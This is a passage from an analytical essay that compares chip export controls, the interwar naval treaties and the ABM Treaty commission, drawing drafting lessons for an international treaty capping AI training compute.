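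The law firm Baker McKenzie says the change targeted buyers who would use many smaller chips in place of one restricted chip. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100 in half. Each half would score about 2,500, well under 4,800, and two would do the work of the original. But each would also have half the area, so its density would still be about 6 and it would still need a licence. A designer can lower the density only by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive.

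Nvidia did roughly that with the H20. It used a die about as large as the H100's but limited the chip to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. A score 1.4% higher would have put the chip in the notification band. Naval architects had designed warships to treaty limits in much the same way.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Outside the 2022 limits? | Outside the 2023 limits? |
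|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | No | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | No | No |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 was a poor chip for training, but it had the H100's full link speed and faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 could therefore compete with an H100 at inference, which means running finished models. This seemed less important in 2023 than a year or two later, when developers were using far more inference for reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The 2023 rule blocked the workaround Nvidia had already used, but it based its limits on arithmetic performance, which was about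 to matter less.

The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload*, a chapter in an online book about the chip industry, describes Washington tightening its controls within six to twelve months of each workaround. But the H20, a chip designed around the October 2023 rule, stayed outside the limits until April 2025, about eighteen months after that rule.

### Licences by judgement, from 2025

In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter saying it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. The published limits did not change. The government cited the security risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that the decision could cost it $5.5 billion.

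Officials seem to have used their discretion as intended when they noticed a feature that the numerical limits did not cover and acted at once. But in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all, although nothing about the chip had changed since April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

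Officials also made the strategic argument that selling the H20, which they called outdated, would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument may be good, but it was equally good in April, so the timing is easier to explain by the magnets.

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. According to ArcaMax, he wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". The H200 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the limit of 4,800, and is more than six times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic.

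Without having to change that limit, the bureau replaced the presumption of denial in January 2026 with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so the drafters probably started from the products they meant to allow. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), the rule required Chinese buyers to screen their customers and an independent US laboratory to test the chips. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China could buy no more than half as many chips as American customers.

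AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the payment was a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is a likely reason for routing the chips through the country. Besides letting someone check the chips, the testing condition brings those made in Taiwan through American customs.

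For most of 2026 the public could not tell how officials were using their judgement. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put six months of licence records online. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips and the bureau approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 272,000 chips approved for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all four of which the Pentagon links to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether Commerce had done any serious security review.

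Companies didn't get most of what they asked for, which could suggest restraint, but the totals do not show how many of the remaining requests officials had refused. The approval figures are harder to reconcile with the purpose of the 2022 rule, which was to keep advanced chips away from China's military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

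Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived, because China was making its own case-by-case decisions. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August it was letting in H200s in small numbers. In November around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Each chip needed approval from both governments, much like a training run under MIRI's draft, and this kept sales low even though each government had its own motives.

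### Renting the chips

The numerical limits applied when a chip crossed a border, so a Chinese company could also get around them by renting restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, without anyone exporting the chips to China.

The bureau issued a rule against this in mid-November 2026, four years after the first controls. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who uses their chips, and exporters need additional licences for five countries where diversion is more likely, including Malaysia and Singapore. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before the rule after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's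 former head. The Wall Street Journal called the rule the latest sign that the affair was influencing policy (quoted in Political Wire, *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce acted too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. This is unusually direct evidence that diplomacy may have delayed a security decision, although Trump was guessing at a colleague's motives. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the technical agency, still had the legal power to decide, but it stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

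| Decision | Security reason officials gave | Other motive on record |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | The chips might go into a Chinese supercomputer | None stated, though a tariff dispute with China was under way |
| Promise of H20 licences, July 2025 | The chip is outdated, and sales keep China dependent | A deal over rare-earth magnets, then 15% of revenue |
| H200 sales, from December 2025 | Screening, testing and a volume cap limit the risk | A summit with Xi, lobbying by Nvidia, and the 25% payment |
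| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | China could get around the controls through third countries | Pressure after the Megaspeed scandal |

### The government's case for flexibility

Commerce says the January rule made applicants meet significant extra security requirements to get an individual review. On this view, case-by-case review lets officials distinguish a careful buyer from a front for the army, while a presumption of denial treats both the same. The government also points to the chips' age. Bessent said in late November that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), and the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still can't buy.

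Members of Congress proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would let them block chip exports. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the country against China. On this view, the freedom to grant or refuse licences is a bargaining tool, and a government that gives it up has less to offer in negotiations.

The two arguments are hard to reconcile. If a licence can be traded for magnets, it isn't a neutral judgement of a chip's risks, or at least outsiders can't tell whether it is. China's import limits also weaken the claim about dependence, because Beijing can see the strategy and refuse the chips.

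Congress has responded by trying to take back some of the discretion. In January, a House committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add a version with a ban of at least 18 months to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). It wasn't yet law, and the H200 would remain under individual review.

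### The computer-speed limits of the 1990s

Fixed hardware limits go out of date as computers improve, as happened with an earlier set of American controls. From the mid-1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers rated above 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. A 1997 law also required exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 million, and required the president to notify Congress 180 days before raising that figure. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that the export rules covered. President Clinton raised the limits several times between 1999 and 2001, and Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days. By early 2002 President Bush had raised the licence limit to 190,000 million, a 27-fold increase in about six years, or a doubling every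 15 months. In 2006 officials replaced the unit of measurement.

### What carries over to a treaty

The old speed limits on computer exports became stricter as technology improved, because they caught more and more ordinary computers. A cap on training compute becomes looser over time. In the 1990s, delays in updating the limits cost computer makers sales, so they pressed Washington to act. Delays in updating a compute cap benefit developers, and no industry loses money from them. Treaty drafters therefore can't count on lobbying to keep the cap up to date, and a fixed review date would matter more than it did for computers.

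The speed of the 2023 revision would also be hard to repeat under a treaty. The bureau could issue its rules before taking comments, and China had no vote. With a treaty, the state whose company had built the new product would probably sit on the body that had to approve the revision. Under MIRI's draft, for example, either the United States or China could restore the old limit after thirty days. Even acting alone, the bureau took four years to deal with rented chips.

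A treaty could borrow some of the drafting more easily. The 2023 rule replaced "and" with "or", so that meeting one test was enough for a chip to be controlled. It also added a notification band below the main limit so that officials could see which products fell there. The H20 fell below the band too, but a treaty could widen the band with little added burden, since developers inside it would only have to report.

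MIRI's draft avoids the problem of small chips by adding up all the chips in a cluster, measured in H100 equivalents, but it counts only arithmetic speed. By that measure, about 107 H20s equal the 16 H100s that the draft allows in an undeclared cluster. Those H20s would have about eight times the total memory speed of the H100s, so they could do far more inference. Drafters could calculate each chip's H100 equivalent from both its arithmetic speed and its memory speed, and count the higher figure.

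The H200 episode points to a weakness that a better number wouldn't fix. The limit of 4,800 stayed in the regulations throughout, and chips with three times that score became exportable because officials changed how they reviewed applications. If a treaty lets a standing body approve projects above its cap, the presumption against approval should be in the treaty text, so that changing it takes an amendment. The body also shouldn't earn anything from the projects it approves. If it charged developers a fee for each permitted run to pay for inspections, it would have a reason to approve more of them. A flat contribution from every member state would avoid that.

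## The interwar naval treaties: fixed numbers and no commission

In February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which set detailed numerical limits but created no body to interpret or adjust them. If a limit turned out badly, the governments had to negotiate again. By contrast, when Nvidia designed chips just under a performance limit, a single American agency could rewrite the limit.

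### What the treaty counted

The five powers mainly wanted to stop a race to build battleships and battlecruisers, known together as capital ships. The treaty lists by name the capital ships each navy could keep and limits the size of new warships (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

| Type of ship | Largest ship (tons) | Largest gun | Total for each navy (tons) |
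|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 16 inches | 525,000 for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8 inches | 135,000 for the US and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 for France and Italy |
| Other warships, mainly cruisers | 10,000 | 8 inches | No limit |

A ship's weight changes whenever it takes on fuel, so the negotiators also had to decide what to weigh. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, explains that the obvious method was to include a fixed fraction of the fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, but the United States objected. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). This suited navies that had to cross the Pacific,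 because they could carry more fuel without using up their allowance. The excluded fuel could be a large share of a ship's weight. The Japanese carrier Ryūjō carried about 2,500 tons of it, nearly a third of its standard displacement.

The definitions of the ship types mattered as much as the tonnage limits. A warship counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons *or* carried a gun larger than 8 inches, so a designer had to stay within both limits to avoid the category. A carrier had to exceed 10,000 tons *and* have the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, so a ship that met only one condition was not counted as a carrier. The first chip export rule left a similar gap by joining its conditions with "and".

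### Three ways to build around the numbers

The cruiser limits soon became a standard design. All five navies built cruisers close to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because the treaty set no total for cruisers and gave no advantage to a navy that built smaller ones. The same powers signed the next naval treaty in London in 1930, and its heavy cruiser allowances reflected this design. According to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States could have 18 ships totalling 180,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 tons each. The British and Japanese allowances work out at about 9,800 and 9,000 tons per ship.

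Japan used the carrier definition differently, planning Ryūjō at about 7,900 tons so that the ship would not legally be a carrier or count towards Japan's 81,000 tons. To save weight, the designers gave it a light hull with almost no armour and a single hangar. After construction began in November 1929, the navy doubled the number of aircraft it wanted aboard, so the builders put a second hangar on top of the first. The ship was dangerously top-heavy and went back to the dockyard within about a year of entering service. By 1936, after repairs and strengthening, it displaced about 10,400 tons and would have been a carrier even under the old definition.

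The third response was to change a ship after it had been counted. The 1930 treaty divided cruisers into those with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less, and set a separate total for each group. It allowed Japan 12 of the heavier kind. Japan then built four Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, which counted as the lighter kind, but designed them so that 8-inch guns could be fitted later. Japan replaced the guns from 1939 and so gained four more heavy cruisers. By then it was no longer bound by any naval limits, so the refit itself broke no treaty.

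If a treaty counts only pretraining, a developer can do something similar by keeping a model's pretraining under the cap and adding reasoning training later. But Japan had to plan the change of guns before it built the ships, and then take each ship out of service for months in a dockyard, where foreign observers had some chance of noticing. A developer can fine-tune a model without having planned for it, in a building that looks the same from outside, and then copy the result to any number of chips. If the model is open, as in step A of the sample project, someone who had nothing to do with the original can upgrade it.

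Under the London treaty of 1936, a navy had to give the others four months' notice before altering a ship in a way that moved it into another category (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). An AI treaty could require notice before anyone retrains a registered model. That would help with companies that want to comply, but inspectors would find a secret fine-tuning run much harder to detect than alterations to a battleship in dry dock.

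### Lawful designs and hidden tons

A navy that built a cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons was obeying the treaty, even if the negotiators had hoped for smaller ships, but one that built a heavier cruiser and reported a lower figure was cheating. These two behaviors need different remedies, though people often treat both as "gaming".

| Ships | Relevant limit (tons) | Standard displacement (tons) | Assessment |
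|---|---|---|---|
| American heavy cruisers, as planned in 1930 | 10,000 | 10,000 on average | Lawful |
| Ryūjō, as planned | Counted as a carrier above 10,000 | 7,900 | Lawful until the definition changed |
| Lexington and Saratoga (US carriers) | 33,000 | About 36,000 | Depends on a disputed reading |
| Myōkō class (Japanese heavy cruisers) | 10,000 | About 11,600 | Over the limit |
| Mogami class, as built | 10,000 | About 11,000, declared as 8,500 | Over the limit and concealed |

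The hardest case is that of two American carriers, which the US Navy was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack, and the US Navy relied on this allowance for both carriers. The clause covers the reconstruction of "retained" ships, so it was doubtful that it applied to a conversion still in progress. There was no commission that could have ruled on the question, and the American reading stood because nobody pressed for a decision.

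Hidden tonnage is a problem of verification. The treaties required reports but didn't provide for inspections. The reports had to include a ship's length, beam and draught, from which a foreign naval architect could roughly estimate its weight. When naval intelligence told the Royal Navy's chief ship designer in 1935 what the Mogami class supposedly weighed, he concluded that the Japanese were either building ships out of cardboard or lying. His suspicion was justified, but Britain had no right to weigh the ships. Redefining a cruiser wouldn't have helped, just as a better definition of training compute won't stop a developer from reporting a false total.

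### Revising the text without a commission

The Washington treaty provided for a conference eight years after it took effect to consider "technical and scientific developments". Any power could also ask for one if it thought a change in circumstances affected its security. The governments met in London in early 1930, about a year and a half before the scheduled date. They redefined a carrier as any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". This closed the gap that Ryūjō, begun less than five months earlier, was meant to use. Japan completed no other carrier of that type.

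This was a good result, partly because warships take years to build. A rule adopted after eight years could still cover the first ship designed around the old one. AI developers would get much further in that time. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier examples, then after eight years under an unchanged compute cap, developers could do what would have taken about 6,600 times as much compute at the start.

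The new definition still left a gap. A cruiser with a flight deck didn't count as a carrier, because carrying aircraft wasn't its exclusive purpose. The 1930 treaty limited such ships to a quarter of a navy's cruiser tonnage. The 1936 treaty, though built on numerical limits, closed the gap with a standard, counting a ship as a carrier if it was designed or adapted "primarily" to carry aircraft. That is harder to evade than "exclusively", but somebody has to judge which purpose is the main one.

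Governments could settle smaller questions without a conference. After the 1930 signing, the United States worried that the word "category" in one article might let a navy replace old light cruisers with heavy ones. It wrote to Japan on 21 May with its own reading, and Japan agreed three days later. Britain agreed in June, on the day it was asked. Governments can evidently agree on such a question quickly when none of them has yet built anything that depends on the answer.

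### The escalator clauses

The London treaties also contained escalator clauses, which let members exceed the limits if outsiders were building too much. Under the 1930 version, a member that felt threatened by an outsider's new ships could notify the others and increase its own tonnage, and the others could then make proportionate increases.

Britain was the first to use the clause, in July 1936, to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers, which put its destroyer fleet over a quarter above its allowance. The United States followed "very reluctantly", as the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported, and Japan announced that it would keep a matching surplus. In December, Japan invoked the clause to keep 15,598 tons of submarines above its limit of 52,700, according to the Press's *British and Japanese Naval Policy* (1936). The totals applied on 31 December 1936, the day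 the treaty expired, so a navy that complied would have scrapped old ships just before it became free to keep them.

Japan cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation", a much vaguer reason than new ships built by a country outside the treaty. The United States accepted it anyway. An American statement attached to Turner and Dooman's *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* recognised Japan as the "sole judge" of its own security, provided that it used the proper clause, so in practice the condition for using that clause had become a formality.

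The 1936 treaty bound only the United States, Britain and France at first, because Japan had walked out of the conference. It lowered the maximum calibre of battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 unless all the Washington powers accepted the change by 1 April 1937. Not all of them did, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The tonnage limit had no such automatic rule. If an outsider built a ship above the limits, a member could give notice that it intended to exceed them, and the members would then consult. After three months, each member was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

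By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances in February, and it declined to give any. Hull (1938) conceded in a March telegram to London, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limit. The United States still wanted to invoke the clause, because Japan's refusal affected American security. Japan had in fact begun the battleship Yamato in November 1937, and it was far larger than any treaty had allowed.

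The consultations began in April. Kennedy reported that the British thought any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*). The French feared that having no limit would encourage other European navies to build. In May the American government offered a choice between a limit of 45,000 tons and no limit for anyone (Hull, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Britain's naval minister told Parliament that the tonnage was higher than his government had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). He added that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being.

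The procedure took about three months, which is fast for a treaty, and the new limit applied from the day of signing. But the rule for failed talks decided much of the outcome. If members couldn't agree, each could build whatever it liked, so the country that wanted the largest ships could name its figure and wait. An AI treaty will probably need a way to respond to states that stay outside it, and drafters could copy the notice and consultation but change what happens when talks fail. For example, the cap might then rise only to the level an outsider had demonstrably reached, and return to the old level if the outsider stopped. That would require better evidence than the Americans had in 1938.

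### What the numbers achieved

The limits on capital ships required large cuts, as the 1922 treaty's own lists clearly show. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a presentation from a publisher of naval wargames, gives a rough estimate that the five powers had to scrap over 1.6 million tons, including new ships. The 1930 treaty removed nine more ships from the battle fleets, though three could be kept as partly disarmed training ships. Together the two treaties barred the United States and Japan from starting any new capital ship for about fifteen years.

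Some of the competition moved to cruisers, and the limits also gave navies a target to build up to. A U.S. Senate document recounts that in 1934 the US Congress authorised construction up to the full treaty limits. This doesn't mean the treaty failed, because a race in 10,000-ton cruisers costs less than a race in battleships of 35,000 tons or more, and without the treaty the powers might well have had both. The move to cruisers suggests that drafters should also set a total for whatever lies just below their main limit. For an AI treaty, that could mean capping the compute a developer uses each year across all its runs, as well as the compute used in each run.

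*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a paper on how an AI treaty should end, refers to the "relative success" of the Washington treaty even though some parties broke its spirit or its terms. Apart from suspension in wartime, no party could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave at the first opportunity. Its main complaint was that the treaty allowed it a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. A commission might have closed the carrier gap sooner or ruled on the American conversions, but it is hard to see how it could have settled the dispute over fleet sizes.

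## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: an undefined phrase left to a joint commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay almost undefended against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Each expected to need more missiles to get through any defence the other built. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, cut to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. Unlike the naval treaties, it also created a permanent commission. The commission was soon needed, because the treaty set numerical limits for the permitted sites but did not define the boundary between ABM systems and other weapons.

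### The phrase

Both countries also had missiles and radars for shooting down aircraft. A good enough anti-aircraft system might also stop a nuclear warhead, so a country could build a nationwide missile defence and call it air defence. Article VI of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) therefore bans giving other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defines neither "strategic ballistic missiles" nor "tested in an ABM mode".

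When it signed the treaty, the United States published its own definition of "tested in an ABM mode," which didn't bind the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), an interceptor would meet the definition if it flew against a target on a strategic missile's path, flew alongside a test of ABM equipment at the same range, or went too high to be aiming at aircraft.

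American officials also used a numerical guideline. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1972 that an ordinary air-defence test should involve a target no faster than 2 kilometres per second and an interception no higher than 40 kilometres. The government looked more closely at tests outside this "Foster box" but never treated them as violations. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute threshold in the same way.

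### A commission without votes

The Standing Consultative Commission had an American and a Soviet delegation, each led by a commissioner, and met in Geneva at least twice a year. It could consider doubts about compliance, work out procedures and discuss amendments. It had no inspectors, and it could decide something only if both governments agreed. Its meetings were private, and it could publish its proceedings only with both commissioners' consent.

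The best account of the commission's early years is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing that was declassified soon afterwards. SALT I was the round of talks that produced the ABM Treaty and a companion agreement on offensive missiles. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, testified that compliance took up only a small fraction of the commission's time and that the Soviets insisted on raising about as many complaints as they received. They complained, for example, about 177 retired American missile launchers, some of which the government had already sold.

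### The disputes of the 1970s

The United States first raised compliance questions at a special session in early 1975. The most delicate was whether the Soviets were testing the radar of their SA-5 anti-aircraft missile in an ABM mode. The Soviets said they were using the radar for range safety and instrumentation, which the United States had said in a unilateral statement that the treaty allowed. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, conceded that the statement "may have hurt us". Senator John Glenn recalled that the Soviets stopped after the Americans raised the matter.

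Another case shows how privacy could make it easier to admit a lapse. Under procedures for the companion agreement, the Soviets had four months to dismantle an old launcher after a replacement submarine began sea trials, and they fell behind on about 41 launchers. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviets admitted the delay and promised to send out no more replacement submarines until they had caught up. An American intelligence officer at the hearing thought that such an admission must have needed approval from the top leadership, and it is hard to imagine the Soviet government making it in public.

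On 1 November 1978 the commissioners initialled an Agreed Statement on the meaning of "tested in an ABM mode". It exempted radars built and used only as test equipment, and *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) specified where such radars could be located.

| Radar used only as test equipment | Permitted location |
|---|---|
| Phased-array, potential above 3 million | ABM test ranges |
| Phased-array, potential up to 3 million, measuring strategic missiles in flight | ABM test ranges, or places where test missiles land |
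| Phased-array, potential up to 3 million, not measuring them | Anywhere |
| Any other type | Anywhere |

A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically. Its "potential" is its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, so a radar that emits an average of 30 kilowatts through a 100-square-metre antenna is at the limit of three million watt-square metres. The two sides also agreed that a missile merely passing through a radar's field of view didn't count as tracking, and that they would bring any new ambiguities back to the commission.

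The commission took nearly four years to agree on a statement, but the statement sensibly set a number for one part of the phrase that had caused trouble and left other cases to consultation. Both sides applied it from the day they initialled it, without ratification.

Graybeal defended the original vagueness. He thought that quantitative limits on ABM testing could have invited the other side "to design around the limitations", as Nvidia later did with the H20. But vagueness also helped the Soviets deploy a missile that the Americans objected to. In the 1972 talks on offensive missiles, the Americans failed to get an agreed size limit for "light" missiles, so they announced on their own that anything above about 70 cubic metres was heavy. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was larger, and broke no agreed rule. The commission discussed the complaint and dropped it, because negotiators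 of the next treaty were already arguing over the same definition. General wording seems to have helped when both sides could accept a similar answer, but in this case the Soviets already knew how big the SS-19 would be and had reason to refuse the American limit.

### What secrecy bought and cost

These cases support the view that confidential discretion kept small disputes from growing. Buchheim told the Senate in writing that in every case over the previous four years, either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern. He and Graybeal had run the American side of the commission, so they were not neutral judges, but the 1978 statement and the late launchers are concrete results. Buchheim also wrote that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. The Soviets could therefore give way without losing much, and the record doesn't show that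 privacy would have contained disputes when more was at stake.

Privacy also meant that the public heard accusations it couldn't check. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets were flagrantly cheating. Senator Edmund Muskie observed that people were more likely to believe a specific charge than a general assurance that officials had settled everything. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* later alleged repeated tests of anti-aircraft missiles in an ABM mode at altitudes above 100,000 feet. That altitude, about 30 kilometres, is still inside the Foster box, so it proves little by itself. Readers couldn't compare the charge with the agreed criteria, which the Congressional Research Service still described as classified in 2000. An AI commission could keep its discussions of individual complaints private while publishing every definition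 it adopts.

Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission's role shrank during President Reagan's first term, while the press widely reported allegations of cheating. The commission still agreed on another technical rule in June 1985. Under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1985), neither side would launch ABM interceptors from a test range, or send strategic missiles towards it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. This removed a common source of suspicion without either side having to prove what a radar had been doing.

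### The reinterpretation of 1985

Four months later, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of missile defences based on new technologies, such as lasers. Reagan wanted to build a large defence, partly in space, under his Strategic Defense Initiative.

Article V bans the development and testing of space-based ABM systems. Article II defines an ABM system as one to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional, narrow reading, this list merely describes the technology of 1972, so Article V also covers an anti-missile laser in orbit. On the broad reading, Article V covers only the listed components. Supporters of the broad reading relied on Agreed Statement D. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, this statement obliged the parties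 to discuss specific limits in the commission if anyone created ABM systems based on "other physical principles". Supporters argued that the drafters would not have needed it if the treaty already banned such systems.

The usual reply is that Statement D dealt with new technology at fixed land-based sites, which Article V doesn't cover. This seems the better reading, since it gives the word "currently" a purpose. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the text at best ambiguous and objected that the narrow reading prevented realistic tests of space-based rockets.

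Whichever side was right, the drafters had named the commission as the place to discuss new technologies, and the United States announced its reading without going through it. Raising the question there might not have changed much, because the commission couldn't have rejected the American reading without American consent. The restraint came instead from within the US government, where the administration said it would keep to the narrow reading in practice and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

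### Krasnoyarsk: a breach behind a definition

In 1983 American intelligence found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty was much clearer here, requiring new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. This one was hundreds of kilometres inland and pointed across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

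That made the dispute look like one about definitions. The commissioners had acknowledged in 1978 that a space-tracking radar can also track missiles, so the type of equipment didn't show what the radar was for. But its position and direction suited early warning far better than space tracking. The Soviets knew why they were building it, and a finer definition of "early warning" wouldn't have made them admit it. The commission couldn't have found a violation unless the Soviet commissioner agreed.

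The American instructions for the 1988 treaty review, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, still made dismantling the radar a main objective. The two governments issued joint communiqués after the 1977 and 1982 reviews, but FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists only separate statements for 1988. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviets agreed to take it down. Political change in Moscow probably contributed more to the admission than the commission's work did.

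An AI treaty that exempts models built for certain purposes, such as medicine, would invite the same defence. Drafters could make that defence harder to use by tying each exemption to something inspectors can check, such as the training data.

### Numbers at last

The other undefined term, "strategic ballistic missiles", caused little trouble until the 1990s. Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, and the United States wanted better defences against such "theatre" missiles. The treaty permitted these defences as long as they couldn't counter strategic missiles. But in 1972 the two governments had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. That missile had since gone out of service, while China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. If any missile with a range above 1,400 kilometres was strategic,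 the treaty's limits applied to a defence against the Chinese missile.

Talks began in the commission in late 1993. The Americans proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia wanted to judge interceptors by what they could do, tested or not, and to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres per second. As with the chip rules, each side had particular products in mind. The US Army's new system, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, would have met Russia's speed limit, but two options for the Navy, at 4 to 5, would not.

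Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock at a summit in March 1997, and the parties signed two Agreed Statements that September.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest target range allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Based in space | Treated as faster interceptors | Banned |
| If the tests stay within the limits | The system complies automatically | Each country judges its own system, with consultation |

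Strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second, so the limit on target speed seemed to leave a margin. Critics replied that an interceptor's performance declines gradually as targets get faster, and that a system proven against targets at 5 kilometres per second could still be fairly effective at 7. A compute cap has the same weakness, since a model trained just below it is nearly as capable as one trained just above.

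The numbers also settled only the easier cases. According to FAS (1997), governments still had to apply the 1978 statement to faster interceptors, and the new texts expressly left its meaning unchanged. American officials insisted that consultation gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system.

### Why the agreements never took effect

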